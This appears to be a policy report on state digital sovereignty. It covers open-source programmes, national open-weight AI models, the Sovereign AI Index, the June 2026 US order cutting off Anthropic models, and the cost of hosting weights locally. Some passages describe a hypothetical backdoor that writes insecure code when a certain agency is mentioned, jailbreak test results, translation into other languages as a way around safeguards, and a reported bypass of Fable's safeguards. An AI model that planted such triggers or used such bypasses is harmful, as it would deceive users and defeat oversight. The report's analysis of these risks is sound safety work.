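Germany's federal government instead pays for software that many administrations can share. openDesk combines open-source programs for documents, e-mail, chat and video calls, most of them from European companies, into one package. A federally owned company, the Centre for Digital Sovereignty, manages it and released the first full version in October 2024. An authority that adopts openDesk does not have to choose and connect the parts, which was much of the work in Munich. Hamburg, which wanted to leave Microsoft in 2020, was trying again in July 2026 with openDesk as a possible alternative, but had not adopted it (Mehammer, 2026, *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft*).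 openDesk has not yet been shown to work across an administration as large as Schleswig-Holstein's.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, pays developers to maintain and secure small components that much other software depends on. The need became obvious in 2021, when a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does, put governments, banks and infrastructure around the world at risk. The payments reduce the risk that free software will fail because nobody was paid to look after it. They do not free Germany from any particular supplier, and they benefit foreigners as much as Germans.

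### What the lasting programmes had in common

The cases differ most clearly in political continuity. Munich and Brazil reversed course after new leaders took over. The Gendarmerie answers to ministers but has kept the same policy for two decades. The journalist Wölbert points out that in Schleswig-Holstein, the Christian Democratic minister Dirk Schrödter inherited the strategy from a Green predecessor and pushed it further. Continuity is not enough by itself, since Red Flag failed even though China had plenty of it.

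Programmes were easier to reverse when compatibility problems kept some workstations on the old software. When Munich declared success in 2013, about 17% of its workstations had not moved, and the cost of running two systems later became the main argument for going back. The Gendarmerie has reduced that share to 1.3%. Schleswig-Holstein's remaining 20% concerns office software rather than the operating system, so the comparison is rough, but in this respect it looks more like Munich than the Gendarmerie. A future government that wanted to return to Microsoft could make a similar argument about cost.

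Successful programmes also moved money from licences to paying people to fix and improve software. In 2005 the French tax authority set up a contract with specialised French companies to fix bugs in open-source software, which other ministries now also use. The authority spent €1.5 million improving Samba, a program for sharing files and managing users across a network, and avoided millions of euros a year in fees. Ordinary procurement rules make such spending harder. Blanc told the inquiry that the rules are meant to prevent corruption and waste, and are less suited to sovereignty, especially when an agency buys finished products. Schrödter (2026), in *Open Source*, wants the law to give open source priority and budgets to shift from licences to development and maintenance.

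These cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. The Gendarmerie had continuity, skilled staff, strict tenders and military discipline all at once, so it is unclear which of them were necessary. Researchers also tend to pick famous or successful cases. Vienna's attempt, which ran from 2005 to 2009, gets much less attention than Munich's. Roth (2026), in *Wie Open Source in die Schulen kommt*, finds that pioneers, the administration and political backing decide whether German schools use open source, but bases this on schools where it worked. Schools that had the same support and failed would be a better test.

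The record indicates that a large administration can run on open-source software for decades, but that free access to the code is not enough to keep a programme going. It is weaker evidence about sovereignty, because licence savings and numbers of converted computers measure adoption, and none of these programmes has had to withstand a determined foreign attempt to cut it off. Boget acknowledged that the Gendarmerie still depends on others for processors and routers.

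### Why weights are harder to maintain than software

Much of this experience carries over to a government that only uses AI models. The French tax authority already had engineers and data centres. Its engineers run open language models on its own processors, and it can switch to another model when it wants. Schleswig-Holstein began a pilot for 1,000 employees in April 2026, replacing the hosted GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The pilot started on the servers of an outside host, IONOS, and was due to move in summer 2026 to the data centre of Dataport, which developed the assistant for public administrations.

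Maintaining and replacing a model is a different matter, because weights are not source code.

| Task | Open-source software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden flaw | Read the code, line by line if necessary | Test the model's behaviour and study its internal activity, with no guarantee of finding the flaw |
| Repair it | Change the faulty lines and publish the change | Retrain or fine-tune the model, then check that nothing else has got worse |
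| Share the repair | Others can review the change and add it to their own versions | Others usually have to adopt new weights and repeat their own fine-tuning |
| Produce the next version | Build on the existing code | Usually train a new model |

Schrödter objects to proprietary software because the state cannot check how it works or rule out unwanted flows of data. Open weights resolve only part of this objection. The program that runs the model is ordinary software that experts can read, and a ministry can stop data leaving by disconnecting the machine from the internet. But if someone had trained the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentioned a certain agency, reading the program would not reveal it. The behaviour would be spread across many of the weights, and tests that never mentioned the agency would probably miss it. The training data would help investigators if the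 developer had published it.

The cost of a successor is a larger problem for sovereignty. In 2010, volunteers who distrusted the company that controlled OpenOffice copied the code and continued it independently as LibreOffice. Every later version could build on the work already done. A state that lost access to new releases of an open-weight model could keep fine-tuning the old one, but catching up with a much better model would normally require a new training run. For a leading system, that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than a hundred times what the French tax authority spent on Samba. The comparison is not quite fair, since the tax authority improved an existing program, but these software programmes were affordable because states could cheaply improve somebody else's work.

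Model weights have one advantage over software. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, pointed out that a foreign supplier could slowly disable a cloud service by ending its security updates, and Boget agreed that such a system would soon become vulnerable. Weights do not need constant repair to keep working. They fall behind newer models, but a ministry can keep using them to summarise reports for years if it keeps the surrounding software up to date.

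### Does openness make AI more secure?

Supporters of open source have long argued that it improves security because more people can look for flaws. Somebody finds a flaw, a developer publishes a fix, and users install it. Finding the flaw can take a long time. Log4j's sat in public code for about eight years. Installing the fix works reasonably well as a step because the people who run vulnerable software are usually the ones attackers would harm, which gives them a reason to update.

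With open weights, the last step, installing the fix, often fails. Suppose researchers discover that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks, and its developer releases a version that refuses. A hospital would benefit from updating, but a criminal has every reason to keep the old version, and the victims cannot update the criminal's copy. Openness can protect a model's users from faults in the model, much as it does with software, but it does far less to protect everyone else from a user who wants the dangerous version.

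The Tony Blair Institute thinks that the argument does carry over, and says that wide use of open tools lets more people examine, test and secure them. A foreword by Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, adds that governments need to see inside the AI they use in defence and health care. Supporters can also argue that outside researchers can run experiments on open weights that a host would not allow, and that what they learn can improve the safeguards of later models, including hosted ones. Old copies of software and free hacking tools also stay in criminals' hands forever, but few security experts would respond by making all code secret, because defenders use the same tools to find weaknesses before criminals do.

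This is a good reply when the target of an attack is software. An open-weight model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, and once a defender has repaired a system, the attacker's old copy of the model is less useful against it. The outcome depends on whether defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The reply is much weaker for biological weapons, because no software update can make people immune to a disease.

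## National open-weight model programmes and what they are built on

About a third of countries now back AI projects in the name of national sovereignty, and dozens of these projects are language models. Most governments that back a language model have published its weights or promised to. But many of these models are built on weights that a foreign company published, so a state with a national model can still depend on that company for the next one.

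### The Sovereign AI Index

The fullest count of sovereign AI projects is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, first published in April. To qualify, a project needs an official basis, such as a law, contract or grant, and a material public contribution, such as money, land or computing time. It must also treat domestic AI as a strategic asset and involve computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset. CNAS excludes the United States and China, as well as contracts that mainly buy access to a commercial model.

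To count in the index, a project with a public budget must have at least $2 million in government funding for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, the researchers judge by signs of scale such as hardware or model size. The $250,000 threshold is very low for a model. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that Votee, a Hong Kong company, trained its Cantonese model for about that much. The index is therefore a better guide to how many governments are trying than to how much they have achieved.

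The April edition covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language-model projects. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, analysed those 50 separately in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026). Forty disclosed how they built their model. Of these, 17 trained one from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, known as a base, and four did both. Some of the 23 projects that used a base used several, for a total of 36 uses. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of these, models from the French company Mistral for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five. Of all 50 projects, 37 had released weights, six more had announced that they would, and only three were clearly closed.

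By June 2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Four-fifths of the projects added in the first half of the year were for infrastructure, so governments are now putting more effort into computers than into models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 21 of about 63 model projects, or a third, as trained from scratch, while the August commentary gives about 40%. The two figures would match if the higher one also included four projects that combined training from scratch with the other method.

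More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Since April, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37%. This share may overstate the projects' independence, because governments can withhold their suppliers' names.

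Spending is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. CNAS warns that these totals mix plans and signed contracts with money already spent.

### Training from scratch in the open

Switzerland's Apertus is the best-documented national model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies of those sites collected earlier. They also published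 the code, the scripts that rebuild the training data and intermediate versions of the weights, which makes Apertus a fully open model.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus model that gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which is close to the developers' own estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. The main run took about 6 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, the same run would cost $12 million to $18 million, not counting staff, failed runs or experiments. A rich country can easily afford that, and it is a small fraction of what a leading model costs.

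Artificialy, a company in the southern canton of Ticino, fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model to translate the canton's documents, as EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes. The cantonal migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages, benefits most. CNAS notes that the fine-tuned model does better than Meta's Llama Scout at this task.

Apertus is much weaker at other work. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that it has been downloaded more than four million times, but that the team knows of only about 70 external deployments. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers citizens' questions, but has not used it in client projects because its answers stray too often from the documents supplied. An engineer at Artificialy estimates that Apertus was already about two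 years behind the best American models at launch. Artificialy sells services based on Apertus, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and audio. In the announcement by CSCS (2026), project co-leader Imanol Schlag says that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

Other governments have taken the same route with different aims. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, started in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million to train open models for the languages of the European Union. Germany's SOOFI project started with €20 million in federal funding and a plan to train a model of about 100 billion parameters. The UAE started earlier and had a more ambitious goal. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in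 September 2023. The model was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and was then among the strongest downloadable models. Newer models soon overtook it, and a developer can keep such a position only by continuing to fund successors.

### Adapting a foreign base

Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Developers usually train the model further on a large body of text in the local language, which improves its grasp of the language, and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Poland's PLLuM, which the country's digital ministry funded, applied this method to Llama and Mistral models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The versions licensed for commercial use were trained on about 30 billion tokens of Polish text, and the non-commercial versions on about 150 billion, because copyright law gave the developers more freedom to use texts for research. Even the larger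 amount is a hundredth of what the Apertus team used.

Singapore's SEA-LION project covers the languages of Southeast Asia. Its developer, the government programme AI Singapore, has built versions on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. AI Singapore's Leslie Teo told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. Ukraine's digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar chose Google's Gemma in 2025 as the base for a national model.

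Legal concerns are one motive for choosing downloadable models. Chatham House, a British think tank, points to worries about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets the authorities compel American companies to hand over data. If a ministry runs an adapted version of Google's Gemma on its own servers, Google does not hold the data and so cannot hand it over.

Researchers disagree about whether an adapted model counts as sovereign. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it does only if others can derive its weights from public sources through public steps. A model built on Llama or Qwen fails this test because the base model's training data is secret. The version of SEA-LION built on Apertus could pass if AI Singapore also published its own steps. The test is good for judging whether scientists can reproduce a model, but it is too strict for judging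 dependence. A Polish ministry can keep using a Llama-based PLLuM model whatever Meta does, although it cannot fully check Llama's training data.

Some models labelled as national depend on foreign developers for more than the weights. CNAS says that Kazakhstan's AlemLLM received direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base model. Gordon reports that in September 2026 Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. A customer that commissions a model this way gains local-language ability but may learn little about how to build the next one.

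### Backing a national company

Governments can also support a private developer with investment, contracts or computing power. France's public investment bank has held shares in Mistral since the company's first funding round in 2023, and French ministries buy its products. India chose the start-up Sarvam in 2025 to build a national model and gave it subsidised access to thousands of GPUs. Sarvam presented models of 30 and 105 billion parameters at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. A company can pay competitive salaries and sell abroad, which is difficult for a public consortium, but its commercial interests may lead it to stop publishing weights.

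South Korea's government launched a contest between companies in June 2025, with five teams and the goal of matching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. It eliminates teams in stages and helps the rest with GPUs and data. One entry, SK Telecom's A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. CNAS records that it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 73 days, on 1,024 to 1,536 GPUs that SK Telecom obtained itself. Training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb above, applied to the parameters in use, which is less than a third of Apertus's total. Anyone may download A.X K1 and use it commercially.

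The second round, in August 2026, exposed a conflict between capability and usefulness when the government eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies and kept three rivals with lower-scoring models. Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning, factual accuracy and professional tasks. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

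The scoring rules explain the result. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgements for 35 and users' ratings for 25. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports Motif's formal objection that the formula had shrunk its lead over LG from 16 points to about four. The ministry replied that the project values practical use as well as performance. This is a reasonable policy if the aim is to reduce dependence, because a model that companies and officials actually use reduces it more than one with a higher score. But it also means a government can spend heavily on national models without trying very hard to reach the frontier.

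The frontier has since moved beyond the original target. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials acknowledged the field had changed dramatically, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. The contest continues, with two finalists due to be chosen in February 2027, but the science minister now describes its goal as getting closer to the open-weight models in use around the world.

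A separate frontier programme is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 3.9 trillion won is set aside for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest for training data, and companies have to match the state's investment. President Lee Jae Myung included the 4.7 trillion won in the 2027 budget plan, Stan (2026) reports in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both programmes, because companies and public bodies would choose the more capable model anyway.

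### Published safety testing

The CNAS index records each project's hardware, budget, licence and partners but not safety testing, so it does not show how many developers test their models before release. Apertus is the clearest case because its developers published both their results and their reasoning. They assumed that anyone could fine-tune public weights to remove safeguards, so they removed some material before training, including personal information and abusive text, and did not try to make the finished model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). They left that protection to whoever runs the model.

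This position is consistent but has two weaknesses. Filtering out abuse and private data does little to keep technical knowledge about weapons out of a model, and people who download a model to cause harm will not install protective filters.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tested risky requests by hand, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing that would have justified delaying the release. Such spot checks can catch obvious failures, but measuring how much the model would help a determined attacker would take controlled trials comparing people with and without it. The main multilingual safety test covered only 12 languages, while the fine-tuning data covered 149. This gap matters because translating a request into another language is a known way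 around safeguards.

The same study tested several other publicly backed models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attempts that got harmful help, so lower is better.

| Model | Main public backer | All attempts | Plain requests, without tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | European Union | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 14.5 | 10.3 |
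| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 31.9 | 10.3 |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 33.9 | 23.8 |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| *For comparison:* Qwen3 32B | none (Alibaba) | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| *For comparison:* Llama 3.3 70B | none (Meta) | 38.8 | 24.7 |

Public funding does not reliably make a model safer or less safe by this measure. Teuken gave harmful help on about half of the plain requests, while EuroLLM and ALLaM refused almost all of them. But the test measures a model's willingness to help more than the danger it poses. A small model may agree to help with a weapon and give useless advice, while fine-tuning can remove a capable model's refusals, after which it may give good advice.

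South Korea's government has published less detail about its contest. The ministry said experts rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management. But it released only the highest and average scores in each category, which do not show what the experts tested or how the other models did on safety.

### How close national models are to the frontier

Limited testing matters less if a model adds little to what people can already download. CNAS finds that every national model trained from scratch is far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Parameter counts are a crude measure, but the test scores support the same conclusion, since the closest model, Motif 3, ranked only tenth. Adapted models usually perform at about the level of their base models, which are already public.

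The main exception is language, because a national model may be among the best available in a language that large companies neglect. The Apertus team worried that propagandists could exploit this strength in its model. The risk falls largely on speakers of that language, so the government that publishes the model has a direct reason to take it seriously.

The stated aim of Korea's frontier programme is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. If it only matched them and published the weights, it would give attackers few new abilities. But any limit on publishing such models would then work only if Korea's government agreed to it, along with those of the United States and China. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon also wants the programme to help defend against cyberattacks. A model good enough for that would probably be useful to attackers too, so publishing it would be a harder decision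 than publishing A.X K1.

### Whether regional pooling would help

Small and medium-sized countries could share the cost of a larger model, but computing power is the obvious obstacle. About 90% of it is in the United States and China, according to CNAS, which uses 2025 data from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 75 times as many as Apertus.

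Apertus's developers estimate that they could repeat its training in 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about seven years on all 10,752 GPUs of Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus, or about nine months on 100,000 such GPUs. In 2025 the EU announced plans for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, so a pooled European programme could in principle have enough hardware. OpenEuroLLM, with €37.4 million, is far below that scale, and South Korea alone plans to spend about 80 times as much.

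Hardware is only part of the problem. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released two months before Apertus, activates 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its initial training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of Apertus's total, yet Kimi K2 was far more capable. Its developers used a more efficient design, trained it more intensively for coding and multi-step tasks, and did not limit themselves to data they could disclose. Teo and Artificialy's Damiano Binaghi say that restricting a model to open data lowers its quality somewhat.

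To approach the frontier, a regional programme would have to pool experienced researchers and good data as well as computers, and let a single team make the technical decisions. A consortium that divides its budget among members and languages may produce useful models without getting much closer to the frontier. If a programme did approach it, proliferation concerns would apply as fully as they do to Moonshot or OpenAI, so its members would need to agree in advance on who could stop a release.

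### Why users of a foreign base want it to stay open

A state that adapts a foreign base model also invests in local data, tests, staff and software to go with it. When the developer publishes a better version, the state can repeat its fine-tuning on that version and gain most of the improvement cheaply. If the developer stops publishing, a state that wants to keep up has to move to another open base model, rent a hosted model or pay to train one from scratch. It therefore has a strong interest in someone continuing to publish good weights.

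Safety decisions can now threaten that supply. Meta's Muse Spark crossed the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological abilities before Meta added safeguards, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said it was not suitable for open release in its current form. Llama is a base for models in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile, among others. Chavez observes that many national projects will have to look elsewhere if Meta keeps future models closed. None of those governments had a say in Meta's decision, and a binding international rule against such releases would affect them in the same way. Alibaba has also signalled that it may keep future Qwen models closed.

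These states may favour a release even when it is harmful overall. Suppose that 25 states would each gain 10 units of benefit from adapting a new base model, and that misuse would cause 400 units of harm spread evenly over 200 countries. Each adapting state gains 10 and loses 2, so it supports the release, although the total harm exceeds the total benefit of 250. If the harm were only 100, the release would be good for the world and the same states would also support it, so their support is weak evidence about whether a release is safe.

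Governments that back a national developer have an additional reason to resist limits. France, for example, sought lighter rules for companies like Mistral during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The argument that states adapting foreign models will also resist limits rests mostly on their incentives, because CNAS tracks projects, not diplomatic positions.

Several things could weaken those incentives. SEA-LION has shown that a competent team can switch base models, so a state need not defend any particular company's releases. Most national projects also use fairly small models for tasks such as translation and document search, so their governments could accept limits on publishing the most dangerous models if developers kept releasing capable smaller ones. Attitudes may also change if open models start to cause serious damage. Stanford FSI suggests that the spread of models able to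 disrupt critical infrastructure across borders could bring national interests closer to shared safety. States would then be restricting releases only after dangerous weights were in circulation.

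## What a state secures by holding the weights itself

In June 2026 the United States government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. A state that runs its own copy of a model cannot lose it this way. But the state still needs chips, power and skilled staff, and it may not know everything the model has learned to do.

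### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. That included its own foreign employees in the United States. A Bloomberg story in News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

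The letter took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

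Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

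Anthropic later repeated the test on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government cut off its allies over an ability already available in a model anyone could download.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable remained restricted, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both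 models on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this publicly, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but Mythos at first returned only for American organisations.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company that it needs an export licence without first publishing a rule. The department had never before treated access to a running model as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

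Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion. Someone who uses a hosted model gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code people can laboriously reconstruct from the version that computers run. Giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as an export.

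An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave the department. But an order of this kind takes effect immediately and a court needs time to decide whether it was lawful, so even a strong lawsuit would have been little help to a hospital in Lyon that needed the model that week.

### How allies reacted

European officials objected less to the restrictions themselves than to being excluded. According to Euronews (2026), the European Commission accepted that powerful models need controls but said these should not discriminate against trusted partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

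At the G7 summit in France a few days later, President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order "strictly nationalist". He warned that American companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and promised more money for French AI (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). He also sought a way for trusted partners to use the models (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

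Many other politicians called for European models. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026), Nolan quotes a former French prime minister, a presidential candidate and members of the British and European parliaments. Such statements commit the speakers to little, and several came from people outside government. The EU's large technology sovereignty package was more substantial, but the Commission had published it on 3 June, before the order. The reaction is therefore clearer evidence of alarm than of a change in policy.

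Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, because it may have reflected a real security concern. The order's wording covered all foreigners, which supports this view. But users lose the model whatever the motive. The motive matters more for predicting whether this will happen again, and later events suggest that it could. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

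The order gave the United States the kind of tool that Farrell and Newman thought it lacked for the internet, a way to make its companies cut off other countries, at least for a few weeks. Open weights are the alternative those countries can obtain most quickly. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that open models appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. A government can still ban them within its own borders, but it cannot disable copies in other countries.

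### What a local copy protects against

A local copy most obviously removes the risk that a provider will revoke access. A copy hosted by a foreign company still carries that risk, because the company can end its service overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise storing the weights within the country, with enough hardware to run them. They also advise states to keep weights they obtained lawfully rather than rely on a website to offer them later.

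This advice could conflict with safety. If a published model later proved dangerous and its developer asked everyone to delete it, governments that had followed the advice would have good reason to keep their copies.

Running a model locally also prevents a foreign provider from logging its use. When Anthropic launched Fable, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attempts to get around the safeguards. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant that a foreign ministry's drafts would stay on an American company's systems for a month.

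A provider can also change the terms on which people use a hosted model. Fable came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests went to an older model. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable future models for testing. Customers abroad had no say in these changes. Someone with a local copy can refuse an update, or test it for months before installing it.

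Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further, arguing that a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms". He wrote this in March, after the US government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and had American agencies in mind as much as foreign ones. He is right that a government holding the weights cannot have its access revoked, but his claim is much less convincing about everything else needed to make the weights useful.

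### The hardware for a very large model

The memory that a model's weights occupy depends on their number and precision:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. For Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter, this gives

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

At 16 bits it would need 5.6 terabytes. A 70-billion-parameter model such as Switzerland's Apertus needs only 35 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on one AI accelerator chip.

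Kimi K3's published files total 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, so holding the files takes at least eight B200s, the number in a standard server. That leaves little working memory, so the practical minimum is two servers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators.

They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator. At that price, the hardware costs are roughly as follows.

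| Setup | Accelerators | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for the weights alone | 8 | $0.24–0.4 million |
| A second server for working memory | 16 | $0.48–0.8 million |
| Moonshot's recommended minimum | 64 | $1.9–3.2 million |
| The same at two sites, in case one fails | 128 | $3.8–6.4 million |

Their estimate of 130 to 180 megawatts for the large cluster implies 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator. Sixty-four accelerators would therefore draw about 83 to 115 kilowatts. Running them continuously for a year would cost about $110,000 to $150,000 in electricity, at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

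Almost any national government could afford this, but the sum leaves out a lot. A small buyer will probably pay more per chip than a company ordering 100,000. The ministry also needs a secure building, backup power, engineers on call and replacement hardware every few years. Most importantly, hardware with enough memory to hold the model may not be able to serve enough people at once. A system that works well for a few hundred officials may be completely inadequate for a national health service.

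Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running models domestically for a government and its critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for testing and staff. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that the accelerators for a single copy of Kimi K3 would be a small part of the total.

### The dependencies that remain

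Chips are the hardest of these dependencies to escape. Even the United States and China, which control most of the computing power for frontier AI, rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. An embargo would not stop a ministry's existing accelerators from running. A state could also buy spares to replace any that fail, and these would still work as they aged.

A government that cannot afford the hardware, or cannot find people to run it, will probably use a cloud company, which brings back some of the exposure it wanted to avoid. Skilled staff are easier to lose than hardware, because experienced engineers can earn more abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore treat training and keeping engineers as part of sovereignty.

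Getting the next version of a model is a bigger problem. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability roughly every eight months. At these rates, the computing power needed to match today's model would fall to an eighth in two years, while the cost of training a new frontier model would rise about twelvefold. A state can therefore expect to rebuild old abilities ever more cheaply, but to fall further behind the frontier if nobody publishes new weights.

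How much a model's age matters depends on the task. An old model can go on summarising reports, but relying on one for cyber defence is riskier because attackers improve. Woodward and Rogoyski think much of the defensive work, such as sorting system logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model, though they call an older model "a floor, not parity".

### Hidden behaviour and political bias

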